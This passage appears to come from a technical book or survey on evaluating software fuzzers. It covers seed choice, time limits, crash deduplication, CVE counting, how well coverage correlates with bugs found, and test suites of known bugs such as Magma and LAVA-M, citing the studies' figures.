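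Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested this technique on 23 programs, running each fuzzer for thirty 24-hour trials per program. AFL covered more edges than Neuzz on 20 of the programs, and more than PreFuzz, an extension of Neuzz, on 18, even though the neural fuzzers had a graphics processor in addition to the one processor core that every fuzzer got.

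Both neural fuzzers run ordinary AFL for the first hour to collect training data. When Nicolae and colleagues counted only the coverage gained after that hour, Neuzz added almost none on nine of the programs, and PreFuzz almost none on five. They also found that the training data contain only edges that earlier inputs had already reached, so the network can't guide the fuzzer toward new code and finds it only by accident.

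The more recent papers on neural program smoothing had not compared their fuzzers with AFL++, which was already available and had the highest coverage on ten of the 23 programs. Nicolae and colleagues also added the neural technique to AFL++ and called the result Neuzz++. On bloaty, a tool that analyses the size of compiled files, AFL covered 14,220 edges on average, Neuzz++ 15,296 and AFL++ alone 15,607. Someone who compared Neuzz++ only with AFL would report that machine learning increased coverage by 8%. The proper baseline is AFL++, and adding the neural network to it reduced coverage by 2%.

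The developers of Neuzz rejected the study. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal*, examined its published code and listed four errors in the treatment of Neuzz:

- A missing line of code left Neuzz in a slow mode that restarts the target program for every input, while the other fuzzers ran in "persistent mode", which calls the program repeatedly without restarting it and can be ten or twenty times as fast.
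- A call to a function that doesn't exist crashed the neural network component, which ended Neuzz's fuzzing early.
- The training data came from several seeds at once, although Neuzz needs data derived from a single seed.
- The coverage figures left out one of the two folders in which Neuzz saves its inputs.

After correcting these errors, She et al. ran Neuzz and AFL on four programs from FuzzBench. Neuzz covered more edges than AFL on all four, from 2% more on curl to 34% more on freetype. Both fuzzers processed inputs at about the same speed.

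The errors they describe are specific, and anyone can check them in the code. Their experiment is weaker evidence, because they ran only five trials per fuzzer and reported means without any measure of spread or a statistical test. It also doesn't cover the other 19 programs or PreFuzz. When Nicolae and colleagues deliberately switched off persistent mode on four programs, Neuzz's coverage fell by between 3% and 44%, which is hard to reconcile with the first alleged error. If Neuzz had never used persistent mode, switching it off should have made no difference, unless the loss came from the first hour, when AFL does the fuzzing.

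How Neuzz compares with AFL is therefore unsettled. The rebuttal leaves the comparison with AFL++ untouched, because She and colleagues did not run AFL++.

### Seeds

AFLFast's advantage over AFL depends heavily on the seed. Klees and colleagues ran both fuzzers from an empty file and from a valid file they had made. For nm and objdump, which read compiled programs, the valid file was a compiled "hello world" program. For cxxfilt, which decodes the names that compilers give to C++ functions, it contained 16 random characters of the kind found in such names. For FFmpeg, it was a short random video. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours.

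| Target program | Empty file: AFL | Empty file: AFLFast | Valid file: AFL | Valid file: AFLFast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129 |

AFLFast had a large lead on nm with an empty seed file (*p* < 10⁻¹³), but the lead disappeared with a valid one (*p* = 0.83). On FFmpeg, AFLFast had no advantage with the empty file but was significantly ahead with a valid video file. The FFmpeg evidence is weaker, because Klees and colleagues report only *p* < 0.05, which might not survive a correction for the eight comparisons in the table.

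The original evaluation of AFLFast used only the empty file as a seed. Its results on nm, objdump and cxxfilt largely held up when Klees and colleagues used the same seed, so the experiment was sound for that seed. But a reader who planned to fuzz nm with real files would have expected too much of AFLFast.

The choice of seed file can determine whether coverage feedback seems to help. On FFmpeg, starting from the empty file, AFL found no crashes without coverage feedback and 382.5 with it. Starting from the valid video, it found about 5,000 without feedback and 102 with it. An ablation study that used only one of these seeds would have led to a confident but one-sided conclusion about the most important component of a greybox fuzzer.

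It isn't enough for a seed to be valid, either. AFL and AFLFast fuzzed FFmpeg with two single-video seeds, one generated and one from a public collection, and found around 100 crashes from one and fewer than five from the other.

Klees and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several kinds of seeds and publishing the files. They also recommend including the empty file, even though many researchers prefer small valid files, which get a fuzzer past the first format checks. Any program that reads files can be given an empty one, and using it removes one arbitrary choice. But people who fuzz their own software often have sample files, and a fuzzer's results with an empty file may be a poor guide to its performance with those samples.

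If the fuzzers in a comparison start from different seeds, one of them can have a head start. Schloegel and colleagues found a possible case in the evaluation of PolyFuzz, which tests software written in more than one programming language, such as Python libraries that call C code. In the published files for one test of Pillow, a Python library for images, PolyFuzz had 58 seed files and Atheris, a competing fuzzer, had 39. The reviewers wanted to run each fuzzer with its own seeds, but the PolyFuzz authors had not released their extended version of Atheris, so the reviewers ran PolyFuzz with each set instead. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's own seeds covered 814 edges and those for Atheris covered 218.

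PolyFuzz replied that it had not kept the seeds from its evaluation, but that all fuzzers had used the seeds from the corresponding benchmarks. The folders may therefore not match the seeds used in the evaluation. Nobody can now check this or tell how much of PolyFuzz's reported coverage came from its seeds.

Few papers give enough detail to rule out the same problem. Of the 150 papers in the review, 46% gave all fuzzers the same seeds and 5% did not, while for 30% the reviewers could not tell. In three of the eight papers with unequal seeds, the difference can be legitimate because it came from the design of the fuzzers or from a fuzzer that could not process a certain kind of input. Half of the 150 papers did not disclose which seed files they used. For experiments with non-empty seeds, Schloegel and colleagues suggest reporting the coverage of the seeds themselves, so readers can subtract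 it from the final result.

### Time limits

Klees and colleagues also ran AFL and AFLFast on nm with three existing files as seeds. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of four crashes, and AFL had found none in any trial (*p* < 10⁻¹³). After 24 hours, the medians were 14 for AFL and 8 for AFLFast (*p* = 0.0001). Two research groups running this experiment with different time limits could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions, each from a highly significant result.

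If AFLFast only finds the same bugs sooner, as Böhme and colleagues expected, its lead should shrink with time, but AFL should not overtake it. Klees and colleagues don't offer a detailed explanation, but they point out that bugs often cluster in certain parts of a program, so crashes can start suddenly once a fuzzer reaches one.

Their results on gif2png fit this description. After 13 hours, AFL's median was still zero crashes, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, AFL had caught up enough that the remaining difference could be due to chance. The original evaluation of AFLFast reported that AFL had found nothing on objdump after six hours, which is about when both fuzzers started to find crashes in the longer trials.

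Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers, 11 of which had experiments limited to six hours or less. They recommend trials of at least 24 hours, with a graph of the results over time, because readers can then see the result for any shorter limit. In the later review, 56% of papers had at least one experiment of exactly 24 hours, and 27% had one shorter than 23 hours.

The conventional 24-hour limit is too short for some fuzzers. Skyfire, a seed generator, took several days to show its advantage over AFL. Schloegel and colleagues advise extending the trials if the fuzzers are still making progress at the end. A short limit can also be right, for example when a developer fuzzes new code overnight and cares about the first eight hours.

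One could try to avoid choosing a time limit by measuring the area under the curve of crashes over time, which rewards early finds. Klees and colleagues compare a fuzzer that finds one crash per second for five seconds with one that finds all five in the last second. The areas are 12.5 and 2.5 crash-seconds, although both fuzzers end with five crashes. But the measure would rank the first fuzzer above one that found ten crashes in the last second, so they recommend it only as a supplement to the graph of crashes over time.

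### Computing resources and tuning

Two fuzzers that run for the same number of hours don't necessarily get the same resources. Schloegel and colleagues judged that 74% of the papers divided computing resources fairly and 5% (eight papers) did not. For another 15% they could not tell. The eight cases were of several kinds:

- In four papers, the new fuzzer had extra time to analyse the program or prepare its seeds before the clock started.
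- In two, the fuzzers had different numbers of processor cores, and in one of these the new fuzzer had twice as many as the others.
- In one, each fuzzer had the same number of inputs instead of the same amount of time.
- In one, an existing fuzzer had more resources than the new one, which is harmless because it makes the new fuzzer's task harder.

Preparation time is easy to overlook because it happens before the fuzzing starts. If a new tool spends four hours analysing the program and both tools then fuzz for 24, the new one has had 28 hours. Nicolae and colleagues avoided this problem with Neuzz++ by making the fuzzer wait while its neural network trained, so that training time counted toward the 24 hours.

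Comparing fuzzers on equal numbers of inputs favors slow fuzzers. If one fuzzer tests 1,000 inputs per second and another tests 100, the first tests 86.4 million in a day and the second takes ten days to test as many. This comparison can still help a researcher who wants to know how well each fuzzer chooses its inputs. But users pay for processor time, so equal time is the fairer comparison for them.

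The effort spent configuring each tool is harder to measure. Researchers know their own fuzzer well but may run the others with default settings or in an unsuitable mode. Schloegel and colleagues did not try to count such cases.

Running all fuzzers with the same settings can still put one at a disadvantage. Nicolae and colleagues ran six fuzzers on four programs with and without persistent mode, with ten trials each. Without persistent mode, AFL++ lost between 56% and 84% of its coverage, while AFL lost at most 35% and, on one program, nothing. On harfbuzz, a text-layout library, the two were roughly level in persistent mode, but without it AFL++ lost 60% and AFL only 9%. An earlier study in which AFL++ did worse than AFL had run its fuzzers without persistent mode, which Nicolae and colleagues think explains the result. They recommend running every fuzzer in the configuration its developers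 advise.

She and colleagues add that researchers who have to modify someone else's fuzzer should ask its authors for help. Schloegel and colleagues contacted DARWIN's authors and learned that FuzzBench ran DARWIN with an option that hurt its performance and was never meant to be part of the published method. They tested DARWIN with and without the option on seven programs and found that turning it off helped slightly, though not significantly on any program. They used the authors' preferred setting for the rest of their DARWIN experiments.

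## Crash counts and coverage as substitutes for bugs

A comparison of two fuzzers can mislead if the experimenter counts the wrong thing, even when both start from the same seeds and run equally long on the same machine. Many researchers rely on proxies for bugs, chiefly crashing inputs and coverage. Only about a quarter of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed counted bugs directly. Their own results for AFL and AFLFast in the previous two sections are also mostly counts of crashing inputs.

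### How one bug becomes thousands of crashes

If a program reserves space for 100 characters and doesn't check the length of its input, any longer text can crash it. A day of fuzzing may produce a huge number of such inputs, so fuzzers try to discard duplicates automatically. They usually compare either the code that the inputs executed or where the program crashed.

AFL calls a crash "unique" if the input took a control-flow edge that no earlier crashing input took, or skipped one that all earlier crashing inputs took. Klees and colleagues show the flaw with a program that checks whether its input starts with "a" and then calls the same faulty function either way. AFL reports two unique crashes for this one bug.

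The overcount grows with the amount of unrelated code that runs before the crash. Suppose a program runs ten independent if-statements before reaching a single bug. AFL can report up to 11 unique crashes, because it counts the first crash and then each crash whose input takes a branch that no earlier crashing input took. A fuzzer that takes more varied paths through the program will tend to report more crashes for the same bug.

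AFL's rule can also hide a bug. If an input triggers a second bug but its path adds nothing new to the paths of earlier crashing inputs, AFL discards it as a duplicate.

The other method, stack hashing, uses the call stack, which lists the functions that were in progress when the program crashed, with the most recent one on top. Researchers usually take the top three to five entries and treat crashes with the same entries as one bug. In an example from Klees and colleagues, the function *format* corrupts some text and passes it to *prepare*, which passes it to *output*, where the program crashes. Two other functions, *f* and *g*, call *format*.

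- With three entries, the list is always *output*, *prepare*, *format*, and the method correctly counts one bug.
- With five entries, the list also contains *f* or *g*, so the same bug counts as two.
- With two entries, the list is only *output* and *prepare*. If another faulty function also corrupts text before calling *prepare*, the method merges the two bugs into one.

Klees and colleagues measured the size of these errors on cxxfilt, whose developers had repaired many bugs since the version used in the experiments. They defined a bug by the patch that fixes it:

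1. Take all 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had classed as unique in the cxxfilt trials.
2. Build every later version of cxxfilt in which the developers had changed its source files, 812 in total.
3. Run every input on every version, with sanitizers switched on.
4. Assign each input to the patch after which it no longer fails.
5. Read these patches and split any that fix several bugs at once. Only one needed splitting, into five.

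Nine patches accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs. The table shows how the two automatic methods would have counted these nine bugs.

| Bug | "Unique" crashes by AFL's rule | Stack hashes (top three entries) | Hashes that other crashes also produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
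| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AFL's rule overcounts the bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Part of the excess comes from adding up crashes across trials, since AFL removes duplicates only within a trial. But AFL also overcounts within a trial. Its median on cxxfilt was about 540 unique crashes per trial, and no trial found more than eight of the nine bugs.

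Stack hashing overcounts by a factor of 66, which is much better, but it also loses bugs. About 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug. Both hashes for bug G also came from other bugs, so a researcher who kept one input per hash could have discarded all evidence of G.

Bugs B, D and E account for 98% of the crashes in the table, and every trial found all three. A trial's crash count therefore mostly reflects how often the fuzzer hit these three bugs, and contains almost no information about the six rarer ones.

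Counting bugs instead of unique crashes changes the comparison between AFL and AFLFast. On cxxfilt, AFLFast found significantly more unique crashes (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per trial, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.066). AFLFast may still be somewhat better at finding bugs, since the result was close to the threshold. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about seeds, time limits and variation between trials might also have looked different if they had counted bugs throughout. They add that small differences in bug counts would make running many trials even more important.

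The patch method can also miscount bugs, because sanitizers don't detect every fault, a patch can stop a crash by accident, and people can disagree about whether a patch fixes one bug or two. These errors couldn't plausibly explain a discrepancy of several thousandfold. The exact factor applies only to cxxfilt, but Klees and colleagues mention a study of other programs that also found that both methods tend to overcount.

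Crash counts can even favor the fuzzer that finds fewer bugs. MemLock (2020) looks for inputs that make a program run out of memory, and uses memory consumption as feedback in addition to coverage. When Schloegel and colleagues traced its crashes on three programs to the underlying bugs, they found that MemLock had far more unique crashes than AFL but had found only three bugs to AFL's four. A difference of one bug is too small to show that AFL is better, but it does not support the large advantage for MemLock that the crash counts suggested. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that MemLock's feedback inflates its crash count because it rewards inputs that nest function calls more deeply, and one bug can then produce many different paths.

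They also found that MemLock's published code lowered the maximum stack size for one program, flex, and that the MemLock paper did not mention this change. With the normal limit, MemLock did not find the crashes the paper reported.

### Counting reported vulnerabilities

Many papers also list the new vulnerabilities that a fuzzer found in real software, usually by their CVE numbers. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue in which researchers and developers can request an entry for a security flaw. CVEs don't fully solve the problem of counting bugs. Someone outside the research team assigns the number, but that doesn't mean the program's developers consider the report valid.

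Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues read, 59 claimed CVEs, 662 in total. The reviewers randomly chose 35 of these papers and looked up all 339 CVEs they claimed:

- 145 (43%) were valid, meaning that the developers had fixed the bug or at least acknowledged it
- 88 (26%) were still "reserved", so the details were not public
- 69 (20%) were reports that the developers had ignored
- 37 (11%) were invalid, for example because they were duplicates or the developers did not consider the behavior a bug

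The true share of valid CVEs therefore lies between 43% and 69%, depending on how many of the reserved ones are valid. An ignored report may still be correct, since some developers had moved on to other projects. In 14 cases, however, the software had been abandoned years earlier or had hardly any users, so the finding had little practical importance.

Researchers can also inflate their CVE counts by requesting several CVEs for one bug. The MemLock paper claims 26 CVEs, but six of them refer to the same bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine, and the mjs developers never acknowledged it. The SoFi paper claims seven vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of major browsers. The browser developers rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

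Even a list of valid CVEs is weak evidence of whether one fuzzer is better than another. The count depends on how many programs the researchers fuzzed, for how long, and how persistently they reported what they found. The FuzzJIT paper, for example, does not specify how long the bug search ran, which engine versions it covered, or how much computing power it used. Unless someone runs a baseline fuzzer under the same conditions, nobody can tell whether it would have found the same bugs.

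### The case for coverage and its limits

Coverage avoids the problem of deciding which crashes belong to the same bug, and 77% of the papers in the later review used it. The main argument for it is that a fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code it never executes. Coverage also provides data when fuzzers find no bugs. In that case, a bug count can't distinguish between two fuzzers, even if one is good and the other is broken.

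Executing a faulty line often doesn't trigger the fault. Suppose a program calculates an average by dividing a total by the number of entries in a file. The program runs that line for every valid file, but the line fails only if the file has no entries. After the first ordinary file, the line counts as covered even though the fuzzer hasn't found the bug. Some test suites therefore record separately whether a fuzzer reached, triggered and detected a bug.

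Other bugs need a particular sequence of steps in different parts of the program. A fuzzer can also reasonably ignore total coverage. AFLGo, for example, targets parts of the program the user selects, perhaps because they changed recently. Klees and colleagues therefore accept coverage only as a secondary measure. They also warn that its correlation with bug finding may be weak, citing a study of test suites written by developers. Other researchers have since criticized that study's method.

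Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested the relationship on real bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with twenty 23-hour trials for each combination, which took about 13 years of processor time. They chose the programs at random from versions in which Google's fuzzing service had previously found many bugs, because most versions contain none and the experiment would otherwise have taken too much processor time. Even so, the fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the 24.

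The trials produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these by the type of error and the top three entries of the call stack, which left 409 apparent bugs. Two professional engineers then reviewed these and reduced them to 235. The automatic grouping overcounted by about 74%, far less than stack hashing did on cxxfilt, so the size of this error varies greatly between experiments.

### Correlation and agreement

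Böhme and colleagues distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code, and whether the fuzzer with the highest coverage also finds the most bugs.

For the first question, they recorded each fuzzer's average coverage and average number of bugs on each program every 15 minutes. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation averaged 0.91 over the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found bugs.

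Such a high value is weaker evidence than it seems, because code covered and bugs found are both running totals that rise during a trial whether or not one causes the other. The correlation also doesn't compare one fuzzer with another. An invented example with three fuzzers on one program shows the difference.

| Fuzzer | Branches after 1, 6, 12 and 24 hours | Bugs after 1, 6, 12 and 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
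| A | 4,000, 4,400, 4,700, 5,000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3,900, 4,300, 4,600, 4,900 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 3,800, 4,200, 4,500, 4,800 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |

For each fuzzer, coverage and bugs rise together, so the correlation over time is exactly 1. But A has the highest coverage and the fewest bugs, and C has the lowest coverage and the most bugs. If *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks and *n* the number of fuzzers, the correlation between the two rankings is

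1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (4 + 0 + 4) / (3 × 8) = −1.

The rankings disagree completely, and someone who chose a fuzzer by its coverage would pick the worst one.

The real data were less extreme. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by branch coverage and by bugs, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.50, which they call moderate agreement.

Rankings don't reflect whether the differences between fuzzers are significant, so they also compared the fuzzers in pairs. The table shows the average share of programs on which one fuzzer in a pair did better on coverage and the other did better on bugs. The middle column includes only cases in which both differences were significant, and the right-hand column requires significance only for coverage.

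| Significance threshold | Disagreement if both differences are significant | Disagreement if the coverage difference is significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* ≤ 0.05 | 11% | 23% |
| *p* ≤ 0.001 | 14% | 21% |
| *p* ≤ 0.0001 | 4% | 18% |

The 4% is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from only 11 of the 45 possible pairs of fuzzers and a researcher has to count bugs to know whether a comparison belongs in that column. The right-hand column applies to someone who measures only coverage. There, even when the difference in coverage was extremely significant, the fuzzer with lower coverage found more bugs on nearly one program in five. Some of these reversals are probably luck, since the difference in bugs did not have to be significant.

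A disagreement of 11% can also hide a weaker relationship than it suggests, because two measures sometimes agree by chance. Böhme and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose coverage and bugs each favor fuzzer A on 80% of programs. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of programs. An observed agreement of 89% then gives a kappa of (0.89 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In the actual data, the average kappa at the 0.05 threshold was 0.53.

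Running more trials brought the two rankings closer together, but running longer ones did not. There was little further improvement beyond 20 trials. With only five programs, the agreement could be anything from negligible to very strong, depending on which programs were chosen. Böhme and colleagues recommend using at least ten programs and reporting both coverage and bugs.

### How noisy bug counts are

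The disagreement between coverage and bug counts could mean that coverage is a poor substitute for bugs, or that the bug counts are too noisy to give a stable ranking. To check for noise, Böhme and colleagues compared the coverage rankings from two random sets of 20 trials, which agreed very strongly. They did not make the same comparison for bugs.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, looked for noise in the bug rankings with a method psychologists use to evaluate questionnaires (*In Bugs We Trust?*, 2026). They randomly split a set of programs into halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this for up to 10,000 splits and averaged the correlations. If a ranking reflects how good the fuzzers are in general, it should be similar on both halves.

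They applied the method to most of the 2022 data, which came from FuzzBench, and to new trials of eight fuzzers on Magma. Magma is a collection of real bugs that its developers reinserted into newer versions of the software.

| Comparison between the two halves | FuzzBench data | Magma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage on both | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

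In the FuzzBench data, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they find in one half of the programs poorly predicts their bug ranking on the other half. Ranking them by coverage on the first half predicts it considerably better. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage and bugs predict equally well. With a single program in each half, the correlation between bug rankings was 0.07 for FuzzBench and 0.18 for Magma. Finding that a fuzzer discovers more bugs in one program is therefore very weak evidence of how it will do on another.

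Noise limits how well any two measures can agree. According to a standard formula from psychological testing, the highest correlation one can expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The reliabilities here are the coverage and bug correlations in the first two rows, which give limits of about 0.56 for the FuzzBench data and 0.7 for Magma. The observed values in the last row are close to these limits. The FuzzBench value is slightly above its limit, which is possible because the formula is approximate and the data include only nine fuzzers. The closeness of these values to their limits suggests that coverage captures most of the information a bug ranking could provide about other programs, and that the moderate agreement in 2022 was at least partly due to noisy bug counts.

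Coverage rankings also settle sooner than bug rankings. In the FuzzBench data, the coverage ranking after one hour had a correlation of 0.9 with the final ranking after 23 hours. The bug ranking took 21 hours to reach that correlation.

These results suggest that coverage is a better measure than the 2022 study alone indicated, but mainly for fuzzers like the ones tested. Most of those are variants of AFL, and nearly all use coverage to guide their search. The results may not apply to fuzzers like AFLGo, which doesn't try to maximize total coverage, or MemLock, which looks for a particular kind of bug. Good average predictions are also of limited use to someone fuzzing one program, since the fuzzer that does best overall may do badly on that program.

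*UNIFUZZ* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) argues that no single measure is enough to compare fuzzers. Its platform reports the number of bugs, how serious or rare they are, how quickly and how consistently the fuzzer finds them, its coverage, and the computing resources it uses. For example, one fuzzer might find twice as many bugs as another but need hundreds of times the computing resources. In a comparison of eight well-known fuzzers on 20 real programs, none did best on every program, and relying on a single measure could lead to a one-sided conclusion. With six kinds of measure, however, researchers can emphasize whichever one favors their tool, unless they decide in advance which is most important.

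### Errors in measuring coverage

Coverage is a stable measure only if researchers measure it the same way for every fuzzer. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues read, 45% did not clearly explain how they measured it. Some counted branches or edges, others basic blocks or lines of source code, and 11% counted "paths".

AFL's path count is the number of inputs it has kept in its queue. An input that goes around a known loop more often can add a path without executing any new code. EcoFuzz, published in 2020, tries to find as many paths as possible with few inputs, and its paper reports a clear lead over other fuzzers on this measure. Schloegel and colleagues ran it against AFL and AFLFast on three programs where it had originally found the most paths, but measured branch coverage over time instead. EcoFuzz covered fewer branches than AFL on all three programs and fewer than AFLFast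 on two of them. On the third, libpng, it was about level with AFLFast.

EcoFuzz's developers replied that path counts were common in evaluations at the time, and that they had designed the tool to find more paths per input, not more branches per hour. The original result may well be correct for that goal. Besides defining coverage differently, the two experiments plot it differently, one against the number of inputs, which favors slow fuzzers, and the other against time. Still, a reader who took more paths to mean more code would have been wrong. Böhme and colleagues also found that path counts agreed poorly with bug counts in their data, and they recommend no longer using path counts to compare fuzzers.

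The program used to measure coverage can also favor one of the fuzzers. FishFuzz, published in 2023, targets thousands of chosen locations in a program, such as the checks that a sanitizer adds. It therefore records coverage inside these checks as well as in the program itself, and keeps inputs that reach a new part of a check. The other fuzzers in the comparison did not record coverage inside the checks, so they discarded such inputs unless the inputs also did something new in the program itself. The FishFuzz evaluation then measured every fuzzer's coverage with FishFuzz's own version of the target program, which favored FishFuzz because only FishFuzz had kept inputs for reaching new parts of the checks.

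Schloegel and colleagues repeated the measurement on cxxfilt, with ten 24-hour trials of each fuzzer. FishFuzz covered 8.44% more edges than AFL++ on FishFuzz's version of the program, but 1.69% more on a version with standard AFL instrumentation. About four fifths of the advantage came from the sanitizer's code, which contains none of the bugs users want to find.

Less obvious errors can be just as large. AFL records edges in a table of fixed size, and two edges sometimes share an entry, which can reduce the measured coverage by up to 9%. Another paper overstated coverage by counting blocks that an emulator created while translating the program as the program's own basic blocks. An error that affects all fuzzers equally may not change their ranking, but DARWIN's reported lead over AFL was only 1.73%, so an error that affects one fuzzer slightly more than another could create or erase a lead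 of that size.

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by saving the inputs that each fuzzer generates and running them all afterwards on one separate copy of the target program, built with a standard coverage tool. FuzzBench measures coverage this way.

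## Magma and other test suites with known bugs

Counting bugs takes a lot of work when nobody knows in advance where they are, as it did for Klees and colleagues and for Böhme and colleagues. With a test suite of known bugs, much of this work happens before the experiment. Its developers must list the faults in its programs and supply an automatic check that identifies which fault an input triggered. Any researcher can then count the bugs found in each trial without examining crashes by hand.

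### Earlier suites

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, compared the suites available at the time with the one they had built.

| Suite | Programs | Known bugs | Bugs per program | Origin of the bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAVA-M | 4 | 2,265 | 566 | artificial |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | 131 | 590 | 4.5 | artificial |
| BugBench | 17 | 19 | 1.1 | real |
| Google Fuzzer Test Suite | 24 | 47 | 2.0 | real |
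| Magma | 7 | 118 | 16.9 | real |

LAVA-M has by far the most bugs, but all of them are out-of-bounds memory accesses that occur when certain bytes of the input equal a particular "magic" value. This resembles the version of the "bad!" program that compares all four characters at once, where a partly correct guess brings a greybox fuzzer no closer to the bug. Some fuzzers have a feature for such comparisons, for example one that tracks how much of the value the input already matches. In ten 24-hour trials per program, AFL++ found 936 LAVA-M bugs in total and Honggfuzz found 825, while AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, MOpt and SymCC-AFL found between two and five each. On most of Magma's programs, AFL++ and AFL performed about the same.

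Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that LAVA-M favors fuzzers that can detect magic values. This can't fully explain the results, because SymCC-AFL solves for the values that comparisons require and still found only four bugs. But LAVA-M measures something narrower than the ability to find bugs, since one fuzzer finds 936 bugs on it and another finds five.

The code added to create artificial bugs can also far exceed a program's original code. LAVA-M puts 2,136 of its bugs into *who*, a small tool that lists logged-in users, and the original code makes up only about 5% of the resulting program.

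The Cyber Grand Challenge programs come from a contest that DARPA, the US defense research agency, held for automated hacking systems. Their bugs are much more varied, but the programs are small and simple, so they can't show how well a fuzzer explores a large one. The suite includes a crashing input for every known bug, but no way to tell which bug a new crash comes from.

BugBench and Google's suite use real programs with real bugs, but have only one or two bugs per program. These criticisms all come from the developers of a competing suite, who had an interest in finding fault with the others.

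### Putting a fixed bug back

Magma's first version consists of seven widely used open-source projects: libpng and libtiff (images), libxml2 (XML files), Poppler (PDF files), OpenSSL (cryptography), SQLite (databases) and PHP (a scripting language). Its developers took bugs that had been fixed and put them back into the latest version of each project, which they call forward-porting. They did this by hand for each bug:

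1. Find a bug report and the code change that fixed the bug.
2. Work out which lines of that change matter, since one change may fix several bugs and one fix may be spread over several changes.
3. Restore the faulty code in the current version.
4. Write down the condition under which the fault occurs, for example that a length exceeds the size of an array.
5. Insert a check of this condition just before the fault.

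Magma puts known bugs back into a current version of each program, with a check for each bug. The known bugs in that version have already been fixed, so the ones put back are the only known ones. An old version would contain all its original bugs, but any that had been overlooked would have no check.

Critics asked why bugs aren't added to Magma automatically. HexHive, the research group at EPFL in Switzerland that maintains Magma, answers that people would have to verify an automatic tool's output anyway. Two undergraduates without security experience added more than 60 bugs in one semester, taking under 1.8 hours per bug.

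### Reached, triggered and detected

This invented function copies an image's color palette into a 16-byte array. The developers had once fixed its overflow bug by rejecting longer palettes, but the forward-ported version lacks that fix.

```c
void read_palette(const unsigned char *data, size_t n) {
    unsigned char palette[16];
    magma_log(1, n > 16);       /* Magma's check for bug 1 */
    memcpy(palette, data, n);   /* the fault: nothing limits n */
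    draw(palette);
}
```

A fuzzer reaches the bug when an input makes the program run the check. It triggers the bug when the condition in the check is also true. Detection requires a visible sign, such as a crash or a sanitizer report.

| Input | Reached | Triggered | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image without a palette | no | no | no |
| Palette of 10 bytes | yes | no | no |
| Palette of 17 bytes | yes | yes | perhaps only with a sanitizer |
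| Palette of 5,000 bytes | yes | yes | yes, the program almost certainly crashes |

Coverage can't distinguish the second row from the third, because both inputs execute the same lines. A fuzzer can reach a bug long before triggering it. All seven fuzzers in the original Magma experiment reached an OpenSSL bug called MAE115 within 15 seconds. SymCC-AFL then needed about 10 hours on average to trigger it, and the other six needed more than 20.

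The gap between triggering a bug and detecting it can be just as large. In one libpng bug, two ways of getting the size of an image's color table can return different values. All seven fuzzers triggered it within two minutes on average, but it violates no rule that a sanitizer checks, so a fuzzer used in the ordinary way would never report it.

The check must not help the fuzzer. If it were an ordinary if-statement, it would add a branch to the program, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep any input that took the branch. Magma therefore updates its counters with branch-free arithmetic. Fuzzers that trace how data moves through memory might still detect the check, so Hazimeh and colleagues suggest repeating the trials on a copy of the program without the checks to see whether the results change.

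The counters stop after the first bug that an input triggers, because from then on the program is in a state its developers never intended. In the example, a long palette could overwrite a neighboring variable with zero and cause a division by zero later. Counting the division as a second bug would be wrong if it could only happen after the first. But stopping the counters means that an easily triggered bug can hide others further along the same path.

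A check is only as accurate as its condition, which usually comes from the developers' fix. If the fix had also rejected palettes of exactly 16 bytes as a precaution, the check would record a triggered bug for them, even though they fit into the array. HexHive acknowledges that fixes are often stricter than necessary, and gives this as one reason why a "triggered" bug may not cause a crash.

A fuzzer can also trigger bugs more often without finding more distinct bugs. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) tests splitting, a fuzzing technique, on Magma. Splitting triggered bugs more often in 39 of 40 comparisons, by a factor of up to 29.8. For distinct bugs, the paper reports only that their number did not fall in any of the 40.

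### The original experiment

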